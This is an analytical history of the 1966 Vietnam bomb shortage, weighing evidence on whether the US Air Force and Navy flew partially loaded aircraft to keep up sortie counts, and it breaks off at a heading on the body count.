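# The 1966 Vietnam bomb shortage and the Air Force–Navy competition over sortie counts

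## Why did the United States run short of bombs in 1966, and why were sorties counted?

In the spring of 1966 American forces in Southeast Asia ran short of bombs. The story goes that the Air Force and the Navy kept flying with partial loads (fewer or lighter bombs than an aircraft could usefully carry on its mission) because neither would report fewer flights than the other. Records from the time confirm the shortage and the lighter loads, but they contain much less evidence about the motive, which has to be tested separately.

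According to Rolling Thunder Remembered's blog post on the air war, *RIPPLE SALVO… The night of “Flight of the Intruder”*, a New York Times article of 30 April 1966 quoted an unnamed source as saying that the Air Force flew 185 sorties a day over South Vietnam before 6 April, 83 a day from then until 18 April, and about 100 a day after that. The source added that some planes were taking off with less than their normal load. The stated reason was to conserve munitions.

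A sortie is one flight by one aircraft on a mission, so four fighters that attack a bridge together fly four sorties. An attack sortie is flown to strike a target, rather than to take photographs or escort other planes.

### Who ran the air war

Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam, ran from 2 March 1965 to the beginning of November 1968. According to Van Staaveren's since-declassified Air Force history, *USAF Plans and Operations, The Air Campaign Against North Vietnam, 1966* (1968), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted the campaign to raise morale in South Vietnam, reduce the flow of men and supplies from the North and make it harder to sustain, and eventually force the Communists to negotiate. McNamara did not think bombing the North could win the war, and called it essentially a supplement to the fighting in the South. Much of the flying was armed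 reconnaissance, in which pilots patrolled roads, railways and waterways and attacked targets they found.

Pacific Command, the joint headquarters in Hawaii under Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, directed the campaign through Air Force and Navy commanders. Sharp sent recommendations to the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the services, who jointly served as military advisers. The Chiefs sent their own recommendations to McNamara, and President Johnson made the final decisions on targets.

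Military and civilian leaders argued over how hard to bomb the North largely in terms of sortie numbers. In February 1966 Sharp asked for 7,100 combat sorties a month, and the Joint Chiefs soon raised the figure to 7,400. McNamara had suggested to the President a minimum of 4,000 attack sorties. For March the two services were allotted 5,100 armed reconnaissance sorties but flew only 4,491 because of bad weather. These figures cover somewhat different classes of flight.

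The services also had to share North Vietnam. At first they flew over it in alternating shifts. The Navy disliked this because it preferred to recover aircraft on its carriers every hour and a half, day and night, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Highlights April 1966*, and the shifts didn't fit that schedule well. Late in 1965, at the Navy's request, Sharp divided the country into six areas called route packages, which the services exchanged every two weeks according to Van Staaveren, or every week according to the Navy. The exchanges stopped on 3 April 1966, as the bomb shortage was becoming critical. The Navy received packages 2, 3, 4 and the eastern part of 6 permanently, and the Air Force had the rest. Later that month General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, gained partial control of operations in package 1, nearest the border.

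Air Force commanders had wanted a single air commander for the whole theatre. Instead, the Air Force and Navy bombed the same country from separate territories, and the sortie tables listed each service separately.

### Why planners worked in sorties

Even before the war expanded and bombs ran short, the Air Force sized its munitions reserve by the number of sorties it would support. *USAF Logistic Plans and Policies in Southeast Asia, 1965* (Wolk, 1967) gives the objective as 121,000 sorties. In the summer of 1965, McNamara set a general goal of enough supplies for 1,000 tactical aircraft to fly 21 sorties each per month for 180 days, or about 126,000 in total.

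Sortie rates also affected deployments. On 26 March 1966 McNamara cut the number of fighter squadrons due to go to Thailand from six to three, based on sortie rates worked out at a planning conference in Honolulu. *USAF Logistic Plans and Policies in Southeast Asia, 1966* (Wolk, 1967), a declassified study and the fullest source on the shortage, describes the decision. If sortie rates could decide how many squadrons went to the war, a service had some reason to care about them. That makes the rivalry story plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone flew a half-empty aircraft to raise the count.

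Sharp's staff also put sorties first when they planned bomb loads for the rest of 1966. They treated the number of sorties as a requirement and set the average load at what the expected supply of munitions would allow. Dividing the expected tonnage by the required sorties gave 1.66 tons per sortie. Planners called this planned load the loading factor. The actual load per sortie is tons expended divided by sorties flown. Sharp then set each service's loading factor above or below the average, depending on its targets and aircraft.

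The other reason for counting sorties was that nobody could reliably measure their results. *The War in South Vietnam*, an official Air Force history, explains that ground troops seldom inspected a target after a strike, pilots' own reports were rough estimates, and it was nearly impossible to separate the damage done by Air Force bombs from that done by artillery or other aircraft. There was no measure at all of the longer-term effects on villages, road security, morale or infiltration. In mid-1966, headquarters in Saigon made assessment harder by ordering that every air strike in South Vietnam be reported as close air support, the term for strikes that help troops in contact with the enemy. The Air Force relied instead on sorties flown, bomb tonnage, ammunition spent, and the impressions of ground commanders and captured soldiers.

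Sortie counts had obvious flaws as a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure), the first being that they ignored bomb tonnage. An F-100 fighter carried about a quarter of the bomb weight of a B-57 light bomber, so it took three or four F-100 sorties to match one B-57 sortie. By Wolk's figures, a B-52 heavy bomber delivered an average of about 20 tons per sortie in 1966, while the Air Force's tactical aircraft delivered about one and a half.

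Sortie counts also left out accuracy and damage. When fighters bombed through cloud on instructions from a ground radar, a heading error of one degree could put the bombs 350 feet off target, and the flight still counted as one sortie. On 12 April 1966, thirty B-52s bombed a road at the Mu Gia Pass, near the Laotian border, in what Van Staaveren describes as probably the greatest single air attack on a target since the Second World War. Photographs taken 26 and a half hours later showed every crater filled. Air Force analysts calculated that spring that one man-day was enough to repair the road damage from one attack sortie, so several hundred sorties a day would keep only several hundred men busy.

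### How the bombs ran short

Munitions use rose faster than anyone had planned for. The Air Force reported using 8,000 tons of air munitions in Southeast Asia in 1964, 148,000 in 1965 and about 364,000 in 1966, a total that includes tactical aircraft, B-52s and munitions supplied under the military assistance programme. In 1965, the Air Force's tactical units increased their monthly use from about 2,700 tons in January to about 21,000 in December.

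Bomb stocks were already poor before the 1965 buildup. After Korea the Air Force had concentrated on nuclear weapons, and in August 1956 it declared as policy that it had no requirement to develop more advanced conventional explosives. Crises in Lebanon and Taiwan in 1958 pointed to the need for an adequate reserve of conventional bombs. According to Wolk's volume on 1965, the Air Force still went on disposing of its Second World War bombs, though it kept adequate stocks of newer designs. When the buildup came, it had to reopen production lines for bombs from 250 to 1,000 pounds and their fuzes. The Navy was drawing down stocks left over from the Second World War and Korea while Navy and Marine aircraft flew more than 8,000 sorties a month.

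Reopened production lines took time to deliver, and planners kept misjudging how much ordnance the war would use. Deployments shifted, deliveries ran late, and presidential decisions sometimes changed the plan of operations, so production lagged behind commitments.

It was also hard to get the bombs from the factories to the aircraft. In January 1966 Sharp told a planning conference that port handling and distribution facilities in South Vietnam were already saturated. Some bombs arrived without fins, fuzes or arming wire.

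The shortage was worst among the bombs the aircraft used most, especially the 750-pound M-117 and the 500-pound MK-82. Fighters and B-52s both used the M-117, and to stretch the supply Westmoreland's headquarters capped B-52 flying at 450 sorties a month for May and June. The theatre never came close to running out of bombs. In June 1966 it held nearly 98,000 tons of air munitions, almost three months' supply at that month's rate of use. But about 45 percent of this was older and less desirable types, which commanders often declined to use on particular targets, and many rounds lacked parts. Sharp told McNamara that gross tonnage was not a valid guide to what was available. Whether there was a shortage depends on whether one counts total tonnage or only complete bombs of the types commanders were willing to use.

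### April 1966

On 8 April Westmoreland reported to McNamara that the shortage was affecting air operations. In the first three months of the year, transport aircraft had flown 940 sorties to move munitions from bases that had them to bases that did not. Westmoreland blamed lagging production, late ships, incomplete rounds and civil disturbances in Vietnam.

The disturbances followed the dismissal of a popular general in the north of the country. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, they reduced the cargo handled at northern ports in April by an estimated 30,000 measurement tons (a unit of cargo volume), but April was still the second-busiest month those ports had recorded. The unrest probably made the bomb shortage worse, but it can hardly have caused it, since the causes went back years.

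McNamara was alarmed enough to send a team to Honolulu on 11 April under Paul Ignatius, the Assistant Secretary of Defense responsible for logistics. Wolk dates the conference there to 11–12 April, but according to the Navy's account, it ran to the 13th. Sharp told Ignatius that commanders had already responded to the shortage by cancelling strike sorties, or leaving them unscheduled, in the first week of April. The Air Force cancelled 515 more between 11 and 14 April. Its tactical aircraft flew 9,605 sorties in Southeast Asia that month, down from 11,991 in March.

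General Hunter Harris, who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, blamed repeated shipping delays and congested ports and expected July and August to be worse. The conference agreed on sorties and tonnages through December: 141,966 sorties and 251,015 tons for the Air Force's tactical units, and 61,720 sorties and 95,906 tons for the Navy. Ignatius put the need at 50,000 tons of munitions a month and found only 39,000 on the way. One of the main fuze manufacturers was also unexpectedly far behind schedule.

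Back in Washington, Ignatius said it was amazing that "no one in authority" had known of the shortages. He and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Cyrus Vance, had recently toured several bases in the region, and nobody there had mentioned the shortages. His remark, recorded in an Air Force memorandum of 15 April, is good evidence that senior civilians in the Pentagon had not heard about them. But the information existed several levels down. Wolk's source for the missing fins, fuzes and wire is a staff study on supply by the Air Force's Pacific headquarters, dated 1 March. The reports sent up the chain of command were full of sortie figures.

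The Air Force was much shorter of bombs than the Navy. It had to cancel flights, while the Navy expected to meet its commitments through "meticulous management", in the words of its own account. The Navy had been giving the Air Force significant numbers of its own bombs, but the conference heard that it would give no more. Sharp then took over the allocation of all air munitions in the Pacific, and before the end of April he ordered the Navy to hand several thousand tons of bombs to the Air Force. Any claim that both services reduced bomb loads to keep up with each other's sortie counts has to account for this difference in supply.

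On 26 April President Johnson gave the highest national priority to producing 250-, 500- and 750-pound bombs, 2.75-inch rockets and several kinds of gun and mortar ammunition. Production could not increase at once, and the three sizes of bomb were still very scarce in August and September. The shortage could have led to heavier bombs being used instead, depleting their limited stock, so Sharp restricted their use on 7 August.

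Total stocks, though, were already growing. In August the Seventh Air Force, the main Air Force command in the theatre, received about 25,000 tons of munitions and used about 19,000. Across all services, stocks in Southeast Asia rose from about 152,000 tons at the end of September to about 197,000 at the end of December, even though monthly consumption passed 50,000 tons for the first time in December.

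By then the Air Force had too many bombs of some types. At the end of October it held 65,000 tons in Vietnam and Thailand, but at the start of the month it had proper or makeshift storage for only about 47,000. Secretary of the Air Force Harold Brown was asking permission to stop the automatic shipment of types it no longer needed, and 13 of the 45 types on the automatic list had come off it by 31 December. The 2,000- and 3,000-pound bombs remained scarce, and Pacific Command expected to ration them during 1967.

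## Did bomb loads fall while sorties rose, and who decided it?

In July 1966 the Air Force's tactical aircraft in Southeast Asia flew 67 percent more sorties than in January but used 12 percent more tons of munitions. Wolk lists the monthly figures for Pacific Air Forces, which ran the Air Force's fighters and light bombers in the theatre. The figures exclude the B-52s, the Navy, the Marines and the South Vietnamese air force.

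| Month, 1966 | Sorties | Tons | Tons per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8,552 | 16,483 | 1.93 |
| February | 9,422 | 16,659 | 1.77 |
| March | 11,991 | 20,273 | 1.69 |
| April | 9,605 | 17,671 | 1.84 |
| May | 8,658 | 10,255 | 1.18 |
| June | 12,068 | 14,352 | 1.19 |
| July | 14,248 | 18,461 | 1.30 |
| August | 14,274 | 19,199 | 1.34 |
| September | 14,402 | 19,545 | 1.36 |
| October | 13,594 | 18,985 | 1.40 |
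| November | 13,562 | 20,819 | 1.53 |
| December | 14,769 | 23,807 | 1.61 |

At January's load, July's bombs would have filled about 9,600 sorties. The Air Force flew 14,248.

Starting from January exaggerates the rise in sorties, though. President Johnson had halted the bombing of the North until the last day of that month, so the Air Force flew only 57 attack sorties there and the total was bound to rise afterwards. March is a fairer starting point, and from March to July sorties rose by 19 percent while tonnage fell by 9 percent. The clearest comparison is between March and June, when the Air Force flew almost the same number of sorties but used 29 percent less tonnage in June.

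Air Force sorties fell in April and May, when the shortage was at its worst, which doesn't fit the claim that the service kept up its flights regardless. In April it flew a fifth fewer sorties than in March and the average load rose, as one would expect if commanders cancelled some flights and filled the aircraft that still flew. In May tonnage fell by 42 percent but sorties by only 10 percent, so most of the cut came from lighter loads. Weather accounts for some of May's drop in sorties. According to Van Staaveren, the monsoon forced the Air Force to cancel 40 percent of the sorties it had scheduled over the North. Sorties rose sharply in June and July, when loads were still near their lowest.

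From April to December, the Air Force flew 81 percent of the sorties planned at the April conference in Honolulu, but with only 65 percent of the planned tonnage.

### How the load became the remainder

Pacific Command made this outcome likely by setting the number of sorties first, which left an average of 1.66 tons of bombs for each. With the number of sorties fixed, any shortfall in supply reduced the average load, so if a tenth of the bombs failed to arrive, the average aircraft would carry a tenth less. The staff could instead have chosen a load to suit each aircraft and target, then calculated how many sorties the bombs would allow.

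For planning, Sharp set average Air Force loads of 2.40 tons per aircraft over North Vietnam and 1.65 over South Vietnam and Laos, and Navy loads of 1.80 and 1.30. An aircraft could carry more than these averages. On 29 June, 25 Air Force F-105 fighter-bombers attacking a fuel depot near Hanoi dropped 188 bombs of 750 pounds each, according to *Gradual Failure*, Van Staaveren's later book on the campaign (2002). That is about 2.8 tons per aircraft, compared with an average Air Force load of 1.19 tons that month.

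The Joint Chiefs knew that Sharp's calculation rested on forecasts of production and deployment, and that such forecasts had often been wrong. Their plan scheduled about 28,000 sorties by tactical aircraft of all services in June. At 1.66 tons each, those sorties would have needed about 46,600 tons. The June allotment was 40,152 tons, and the B-52s probably drew on it too. Because 1.66 tons was a nine-month average, the plan could still have worked despite a shortfall in an early month. But in June itself the aircraft had to carry less than the average load or fly fewer sorties.

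Westmoreland's headquarters had capped B-52 sorties, and the average load per bomber rose from 17.4 tons in January to 24.6 tons in June. Changes to the bombers themselves may explain the heavier loads, but the cap still shows that commanders could ration flights when they chose to.

### The dispute of May and June

By early May Sharp had to choose between fewer flights and lighter loads, and he indicated that he did not plan to cut the sortie rate. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, feared that aircraft would go out with less than they could carry. With the other Joint Chiefs' support, he argued for the existing policy of loading aircraft fully whenever a full load would advance the mission.

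The head of the Air Force opposed light loads, though his service's loads had just fallen by a third in a month. The officer who kept the sortie rate up was an admiral, but he commanded both services' operations in the Pacific. Wolk follows the argument only among senior officers and officials, so we can't tell from this account what wing and squadron commanders wanted, and they made their own decisions about what to load on each aircraft.

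McNamara gave McConnell part of what he wanted. He would not approve heavier use of munitions just because aircraft could carry more, and he doubted that the forces could use more than 60,000 tons a month. But in late June he ordered sortie rates reduced rather than bomb loads.

The Air Force then flew 2,180 more sorties in July than in June. Wolk does not trace what became of McNamara's order, but one likely reason it failed to lower the count is that June's total was below plan, so sorties could rise in July even if the planned rate was cut. The plan had called for 14,250 Air Force sorties in June, but four fighter squadrons arrived late, and the Air Force did not reach that level until July, when it flew 14,248.

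Washington also wanted more bombing. The President gave first priority to destroying North Vietnam's fuel supplies, and on 9 July the Joint Chiefs raised the number of attack sorties authorised over the North and Laos from 8,100 to 10,100 a month. Sorties over the North made up about four-fifths of the Air Force's increase between June and July, according to Van Staaveren's monthly figures.

McNamara's message had also changed. He met Sharp in Hawaii on 8 July, disturbed by a report that the forces had not used their full June allotment of munitions. He told Sharp to forecast what the air campaign needed, use it, and leave production to the Defense Department. Sharp could hardly have taken this as an instruction to hold back. On 20 July McNamara approved a rate of about 73,700 tons a month for production planning, well above the 60,000 he had doubted the forces could use.

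In a directive of 2 October, Sharp told his commands that the sorties allotted for North Vietnam and Laos indicated how much effort should go into each area and were not totals they had to reach. Commanders were not to press units beyond a reasonable point. The Joint Chiefs cited the directive in a paper on aircraft losses, in which they conceded that some pilots had been overworked. The directive suggests that some units were treating the allotments as quotas, since Sharp would otherwise have had little reason to issue it.

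### Other explanations for the lighter loads

A change in where the aircraft flew does not explain the fall in average bomb load. Sharp planned heavier loads for North Vietnam than for South Vietnam and Laos, and the North's share of Air Force sorties rose from under 1 percent in January to 21 percent in March and 43 percent in July. That shift would have raised the average if aircraft had carried the planned loads. With July's mix of missions, Sharp's loading factors would have produced an average of nearly 2 tons, but the actual average was 1.30 tons.

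Average bomb loads fell both over North Vietnam and over South Vietnam and Laos. A July 1967 report on Rolling Thunder by Project CHECO, the Air Force's programme for documenting the air war, charts the tonnage each service dropped on the North. Dividing the Air Force's tonnage by Van Staaveren's sortie counts gives an average load over the North of about 2.2 tons in February, 1.5 from April to June and 1.65 in July. Subtracting the North from Wolk's totals leaves South Vietnam and Laos, where the average load fell from about 1.9 tons in April to about 1.0 in June and July. These figures are rough because the three sources may not count exactly the same flights, though their sortie totals for the year differ by only about 1 percent. They suggest that commanders saved scarce bombs for the North and let loads fall furthest elsewhere.

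Wolk's table has no Navy column, but the same division gives Navy loads over the North. They were a little under 1 ton in February, about 1.1 to 1.2 tons from March to October, and 1.4 or 1.5 tons in November and December. These figures are less certain than the Air Force's, which add up to the yearly total that Project CHECO prints separately. If they are right, Navy aircraft carried well under the 1.80 tons Sharp had planned, but they had done so even before the April crisis. Their loads did not drop in May, so the sudden fall, at least over the North, was limited to the Air Force.

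Smaller bombs explain part of the fall. The older types that Sharp classed as substitutes included 100-pound and 250-pound bombs, and an aircraft can carry only a limited number of bombs. Six 750-pound bombs weigh 2.25 tons and six 250-pound bombs weigh 0.75 tons, so a load can shrink by two-thirds with no rack left empty. Both that aircraft and one with half its racks empty would count as carrying a partial load. Average tonnage therefore can't distinguish a commander who uses the only bombs on the base from one who splits a full load between two aircraft to get a second sortie.

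The heaviest bombs had less effect on the average load. Sharp stopped all use of them in October, but the average kept rising until the end of the year.

Missing parts also kept many bombs on the ground. Of the 3,983 bombs of one 1,000-pound type that reached Vietnam in June, 1,030 came without tail fins. The share of incomplete rounds in the theatre fell from more than a quarter on 1 June to about 6 percent by November. Modern, complete munitions made up only 43,100 tons of June's stock, hardly more than one month's allotment. All this explains why usable bombs were scarce, but not why commanders spread them over so many flights.

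The forces used 33,547 of the 40,152 tons of bombs allotted for June, and McNamara was annoyed that about a sixth went unused. Sharp blamed the state of the stocks, late deliveries, the delayed squadrons and bad weather. The Air Force flew 1,841 fewer sorties than planned and the Navy 394 fewer. Even if all the leftover bombs had been usable and in the right place, they would have added only about a quarter of a ton to each tactical sortie that month, which was not enough to bring the Air Force back to its April load.

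Wolk doesn't break the loads down by type of aircraft, so changes in the mix of aircraft may have had some effect. New squadrons could change the average gradually, but they are unlikely to have caused a drop from 1.84 tons to 1.18 in one month.

### What lighter loads cost, and what they gained

Dropping 120 tons of bombs on targets in North Vietnam would take 50 sorties at 2.4 tons per aircraft and 100 at 1.2 tons, so twice as many flights would be exposed to anti-aircraft guns. According to Van Staaveren's 1968 history, the Air Force lost 138 aircraft in 44,482 attack sorties over the North in 1966, or 3.1 per thousand. At that rate, the expected loss would rise from 0.16 aircraft for 50 sorties to 0.31 for 100.

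The difference is small for one operation but substantial over a year. In 1966 the Air Force dropped about 70,100 tons on the North. At Sharp's planned 2.4 tons per sortie, that would have taken about 29,200 attack sorties, some 15,300 fewer than the Air Force flew. At the average loss rate, those extra sorties would have led to the loss of about 47 aircraft, each with a crew of one (F-105) or two (F-4C).

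Those 47 aircraft illustrate the stakes, but their loss can't be attributed to light loads, because commanders with more bombs might have flown just as often and dropped more. The danger also varied by time of day and region. In the first seven months of 1966, the loss rate for armed reconnaissance over North Vietnam and Laos was 0.84 aircraft per thousand sorties at night and 4.27 by day. Over South Vietnam, where loads seem to have fallen furthest, the Air Force lost 76 aircraft to enemy action in a year of about 70,400 attack sorties, roughly a third of the rate over the North.

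There was also a reasonable case for flying with light loads. Pilots on armed reconnaissance were often looking for trucks, boats and small stores of fuel, which did not take two tons of bombs to destroy. Two aircraft with half-loads could also search two roads, while one with a full load could search only one. Even large targets did not always need heavy loads. Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* recounts that at the end of June, 18 Navy aircraft largely demolished a fuel depot at Bac Giang, north-east of Hanoi, with 48 bombs of 500 pounds, or about two-thirds of a ton per aircraft.

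Every extra flight added risk, however small the target. By October Pacific Air Forces had concluded that attacks on North Vietnam's scattered fuel stores no longer justified the aircraft losses.

A heavier bomb load also makes an aircraft burn more fuel, which shortens the distance it can fly without refuelling. Project CHECO noted that heavily laden strike aircraft lacked manoeuvrability, and that pilots who met enemy fighters often had to jettison their bombs to escape. This happened to 77 aircraft between January and mid-October, 56 of them in September. The jettisoned bombs were wasted, but 77 cases are few compared with the tens of thousands of sorties flown over the North.

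These advantages may well have made lighter loads sensible on particular missions, and McConnell's policy allowed for that, since it called for full loads only where they would help. But they are a much less convincing explanation for the fall in the average load. Trucks were just as small and bombs just as heavy in March as in May, yet the average dropped suddenly when usable bombs were scarcest, then rose every month from June to December as the supply improved.

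## Was rivalry between the services the reason, and what did Congress find?

The Air Force and the Navy did compete, and officers from both later recalled pressure to keep flying. But the two histories that tell the partial-load story most directly quote no order to lighten bomb loads to raise the sortie count, and no commander who admitted doing so. No senator or witness is known to have raised the charge in Congress.

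The partial loads could fairly be called gaming if commanders raised the sortie count at the expense of the bombing it was meant to measure. A higher count must have brought some reward, and someone must have chosen the lighter loads rather than run out of bombs. Whoever chose them must have known that fewer flights with fuller loads would do more, and would probably have chosen differently if nobody had been counting. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because orders from Hawaii and demands from Washington for more bombing also kept the number of flights up in the summer of 1966.

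### What a high count was worth

Fey's 2016 thesis on the aircraft of the carrier Oriskany, *The Effects of Leadership on Carrier Air Wing Sixteen's Loss Rates*, makes the fullest case that high sortie counts were rewarded. Fey writes that McNamara judged Rolling Thunder by sortie rates because he had no other criterion. Careers and reputations came to depend on the count, and the service that looked worse risked losing money in the next round of appropriations. The Navy had a lot at stake because it was seeking funds for a new generation of very expensive carriers.

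This is plausible, given that McNamara had already used sortie rates to cut the number of squadrons going to Thailand. But Fey gives no example of a service losing money or an officer losing a promotion because of a low count.

There is better evidence that airmen felt pressure to fly. Fey quotes Wynn Foster, a naval aviator in one of the Oriskany's attack squadrons, who thought that by November 1965 "daily sortie production had become an end in itself". Naval air stations in the United States had posters reminding crews that safety was paramount. The squadron's scheduling officer put up his own notice saying that "GETTIN' THEM SORTIES OUT" was paramount. Foster was an eyewitness, but he was complaining about unsafe flying conditions and overworked pilots, and he did not mention bomb loads. He was also describing a time several months before the bomb shortage became critical.

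The most direct evidence of a race with the Navy is a footnote in Clodfelter's 1987 doctoral dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War* (p. 177). In July 1966, General William Momyer had just taken over the Seventh Air Force. Bad weather was hiding targets in the Red River valley, so he grounded his units and had the ground crews do maintenance. The Pentagon soon sent a message telling him to fly so that the Navy would not record a higher sortie count.

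Clodfelter's source was William Greenhalgh, a former deputy director of targets on the Seventh Air Force's intelligence staff, whom he interviewed in May 1985. Greenhalgh was well placed to hear of such a message, but he was recalling it nearly nineteen years later, and Clodfelter does not cite the message itself or name the sender. If Greenhalgh remembered correctly, someone in the Pentagon was pressing for more flights within weeks of McNamara's order to reduce sortie rates. That would be strong evidence that the count mattered in Washington, though the message concerned flying in bad weather rather than how many bombs the aircraft carried.

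Other testimony about the rivalry doesn't clearly concern sorties. Clodfelter writes that Navy units competed with Air Force squadrons for higher sortie totals, and supports this with a remark by Lieutenant General Joseph Moore, Momyer's predecessor: "Putting it bluntly, it was a competition." *Control, Coordinate, or Deconflict?*, by Berg, an Air Force officer, quotes more of the same 1969 interview, in which Moore went on to say that the competition was over the Navy "providing tactical air on the scale that the US Air Force could do". "Scale" could well mean the number of flights, but Moore doesn't mention sorties in either quotation.

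Major General Gilbert Meyers, who served as deputy to both men, described a race to hit targets. For a time each service received three new targets every two weeks, and callers kept asking Meyers why the Navy had hit its targets and he had not. Berg thinks this sounds like healthy competition. He also quotes General McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, as saying in 1969 that everybody had wanted to show he could do better than anyone else, but that the rivalry soon subsided. Berg deals only with senior officers, and says lower-ranking men saw things differently.

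### Who says the loads were cut for the count?

Clodfelter writes, in a single sentence, that President Johnson's limits on the number of sorties intensified the services' rivalry for missions, which led to raids in poor weather and to lighter bomb loads during the 1966 shortage. He quotes no document to support this but cites two earlier books: Robert Gallucci's *Neither Peace nor Honor* (1975), a study of the bureaucratic politics of the war, and *The Air War in Indochina* (1972), by a Cornell University study group.

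Clodfelter quotes an unnamed Air Force pilot who wrote in 1966 that nothing was more demoralising than seeing an F-4 fighter taxi out with only two bombs on its racks. The pilot added that it looked better for the commander and the service "to show 200 sorties on paper", even when 40 or 50 would do the same job. Clodfelter took the passage from John Morrocco's narrative history *Thunder from Above* (1984).

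The pilot's complaint comes closer to the usual story than anything else quoted in these histories. Writing at the time, he linked light loads to the sortie count. He had presumably seen the lightly loaded aircraft himself, but he was inferring what his superiors wanted and gave no sign of having seen their orders.

His numbers are also too high to describe the air war in general. At June's average of 1.19 tons, 200 Air Force sorties carried about 238 tons. Delivering that with 40 or 50 aircraft would have required roughly five or six tons on each. The F-105s that attacked the fuel depot near Hanoi on 29 June carried 2.8 tons each, and at that load it would have taken about 85 aircraft. That is still fewer than half as many flights, so he had a point, and the ratio may have been as bad as he said on the missions he saw.

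Fey describes a more extreme case. He writes on page 30 that, because of the shortage, six aircraft would go out with one bomb each "simply to keep up the sortie rate", when a single aircraft could have carried all six bombs. If that happened as described, it was gaming by any definition. But Fey names no unit, date or witness, so he may be describing a real mission or illustrating a general complaint.

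Flights with only one or two bombs can't have been typical. The Air Force's average load never fell below 1.18 tons, or about three 750-pound bombs, in any month of 1966. A minority of aircraft could still have flown with one or two bombs while others carried much more. Monthly averages would not show this, but squadron loading records for particular missions might.

Some complaints about light loads did not mention sortie counts. Clodfelter quotes the diary of Eliot Tozer, a Navy pilot who was bitter about dropping "limited ordnance, on rare targets" in an unpopular war. Tozer blamed the limits on the campaign in general.

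Senior officers heard the argument that fuller loads would do more. McConnell made it to Sharp and McNamara in May and June, and Fey reports that the Joint Chiefs consistently wanted full loads to give strikes a reasonable chance of success. So when Sharp kept the sortie rate up, he knew that the alternative was fewer flights with more bombs on each. It is harder to say what a wing commander knew or believed about a particular mission.

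### What rivalry leaves unexplained

The services were rivals in both April and May 1966, but in April the Air Force let its sortie count fall. If it had wanted above all to match the Navy's count, it would have flown more sorties that month with fewer bombs on each. Bomb loads fell sharply only in May, after the Honolulu conference had fixed the number of sorties and Sharp had indicated that he would not reduce the rate. The change in policy fits this timing much better than rivalry does, although rivalry may have influenced the numbers each service requested at Honolulu.

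Sharp is unlikely to have taken sides in a competition between the services, since both flew under his command. In April he ordered the Navy to give bombs to the Air Force, which makes it less likely that he was trying to help the Navy win. He may still have cared too much about the total number of sorties, since he requested a total from Washington and Washington allotted him one, but he could have done so without any rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy.

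The Navy's conduct doesn't fit a simple competition over sortie counts either, since it helped the Air Force fly by giving it bombs until that spring. The Navy stopped when supplies became critical, perhaps because of rivalry, or perhaps because it could barely meet its own commitments.

There is also little sign that the shortage forced the Navy to lighten its loads. Fey finds that the shortage apparently did not affect the Oriskany's air wing, and the Navy's estimated average load over North Vietnam did not drop in May. This counts against the popular story that both services reduced their aircraft's bomb loads to keep up with each other's sortie counts.

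The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the Air Force, short of bombs, flew planes with light bomb loads to avoid falling behind the better-supplied Navy in sorties. The pilot's complaint and Greenhalgh's recollection both fit this claim. The main difficulty is that McConnell was arguing for full loads at the time, with the support of the other Joint Chiefs, including the head of the Navy. But the Air Force may have wanted both full loads and a high sortie count. If the message to Momyer came from Air Force headquarters, then headquarters was asking for both, and commanders short of bombs could not deliver both.

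### McNamara's denials and the bombs from West Germany

McNamara publicly denied throughout that there was a shortage. Fey quotes his reply to reporters: "All this baloney about lack of bomb production is completely misleading." He said this no later than 20 April 1966, when *The Denver Post* printed a cartoon mocking the remark. By then Westmoreland had reported the shortage to McNamara, and Ignatius had found that too few munitions were on the way. McNamara could have pointed to the large total stock in the theatre, but his remark was about production, and it was misleading.

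According to Fey, newspapers reported in April that the Defense Department had bought back 5,570 bombs from West Germany at $21 each after selling them as scrap for $1.70 each. The department later admitted buying back 18,000 bombs it had sold to various countries. Clodfelter, following Morrocco, dates the German purchase to February and gives the number as 5,000, at the same prices. The two accounts probably describe the same purchase, which the press reported two months later.

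By Fey's figures, the government sold the German bombs for about $9,500 and bought them back for about $117,000. The sum was trivial by the standards of the war, and the quantity probably was too. Clodfelter mentions the purchase while discussing the shortage of 750-pound bombs. If the German bombs were that size, they weighed about 2,100 tons, a fifth of what the Air Force's tactical aircraft used in May. But a department with plenty of bombs is unlikely to have bought back its own scrap at twelve times the price.

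The denials suggest another possible motive for light loads. Reporters could easily notice fewer flights, as *The New York Times* did that April, but fewer bombs on each aircraft were much harder to notice. An official who wanted to play down the shortage might therefore have preferred to keep the flights going. There is no evidence that anyone reasoned this way, and McNamara's own order in late June is evidence against it.

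### What reached Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, under Senator John Stennis, was the body most likely to uncover the practice. Its hearings on ammunition ran from 26 January to 17 March 1966. They ended before the April crisis and well before the sharp fall in loads, so the witnesses could not have explained that fall.

The subcommittee took up tactical air power on 9 and 10 May, before there were any figures for the month. Witnesses could have described individual aircraft going out half-empty, but they could not have shown the senators that the average load had dropped by a third.

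The subcommittee's July 1966 report was the first that could have covered the events of May and June. Another report followed on 22 March 1967, with the Pentagon's replies. The first half of that report covers aircraft, crews and spare parts, and does not mention partial loads. If the subcommittee did look into partial loads, the evidence is most likely in the July report or the rest of the 1967 one. There is no known congressional finding on whether the services flew partial loads to compete on sorties.

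The subcommittee held its best-known hearings on the air war later, in August 1967. Berg notes that none of the service chiefs or commanders who testified disparaged another service or showed any other open sign of rivalry. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the chiefs had come to argue for fewer political restrictions on bombing, and Berg himself suggests that senior officers may have united against McNamara. Admitting that the Air Force had wasted flights to outdo the Navy would have damaged their common case.

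Clodfelter drew on these hearings for other criticisms of the campaign, such as Meyers's testimony that many of the targets assigned in 1966 were abandoned complexes built by the French. But he cites only the two earlier books, and no testimony to Congress, for his statement that rivalry led to lighter bomb loads.

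## How does the case compare with the body count, and what does it show about optimising a proxy?

In *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, Clodfelter (2015) writes that the sortie count became the measure of success for air commanders, much as the body count, the reported number of enemy dead, had for commanders on the ground. He adds that the sortie count often led to promotions, but names no officer promoted because of it. He had repeated the partial-load story in his dissertation nearly thirty years earlier, and here he says that both services flew partial loads, although the Navy's estimated loads over the North did not drop when the shortage was at its worst. The comparison is still useful because the two counts went wrong in different ways.

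### How the body count worked

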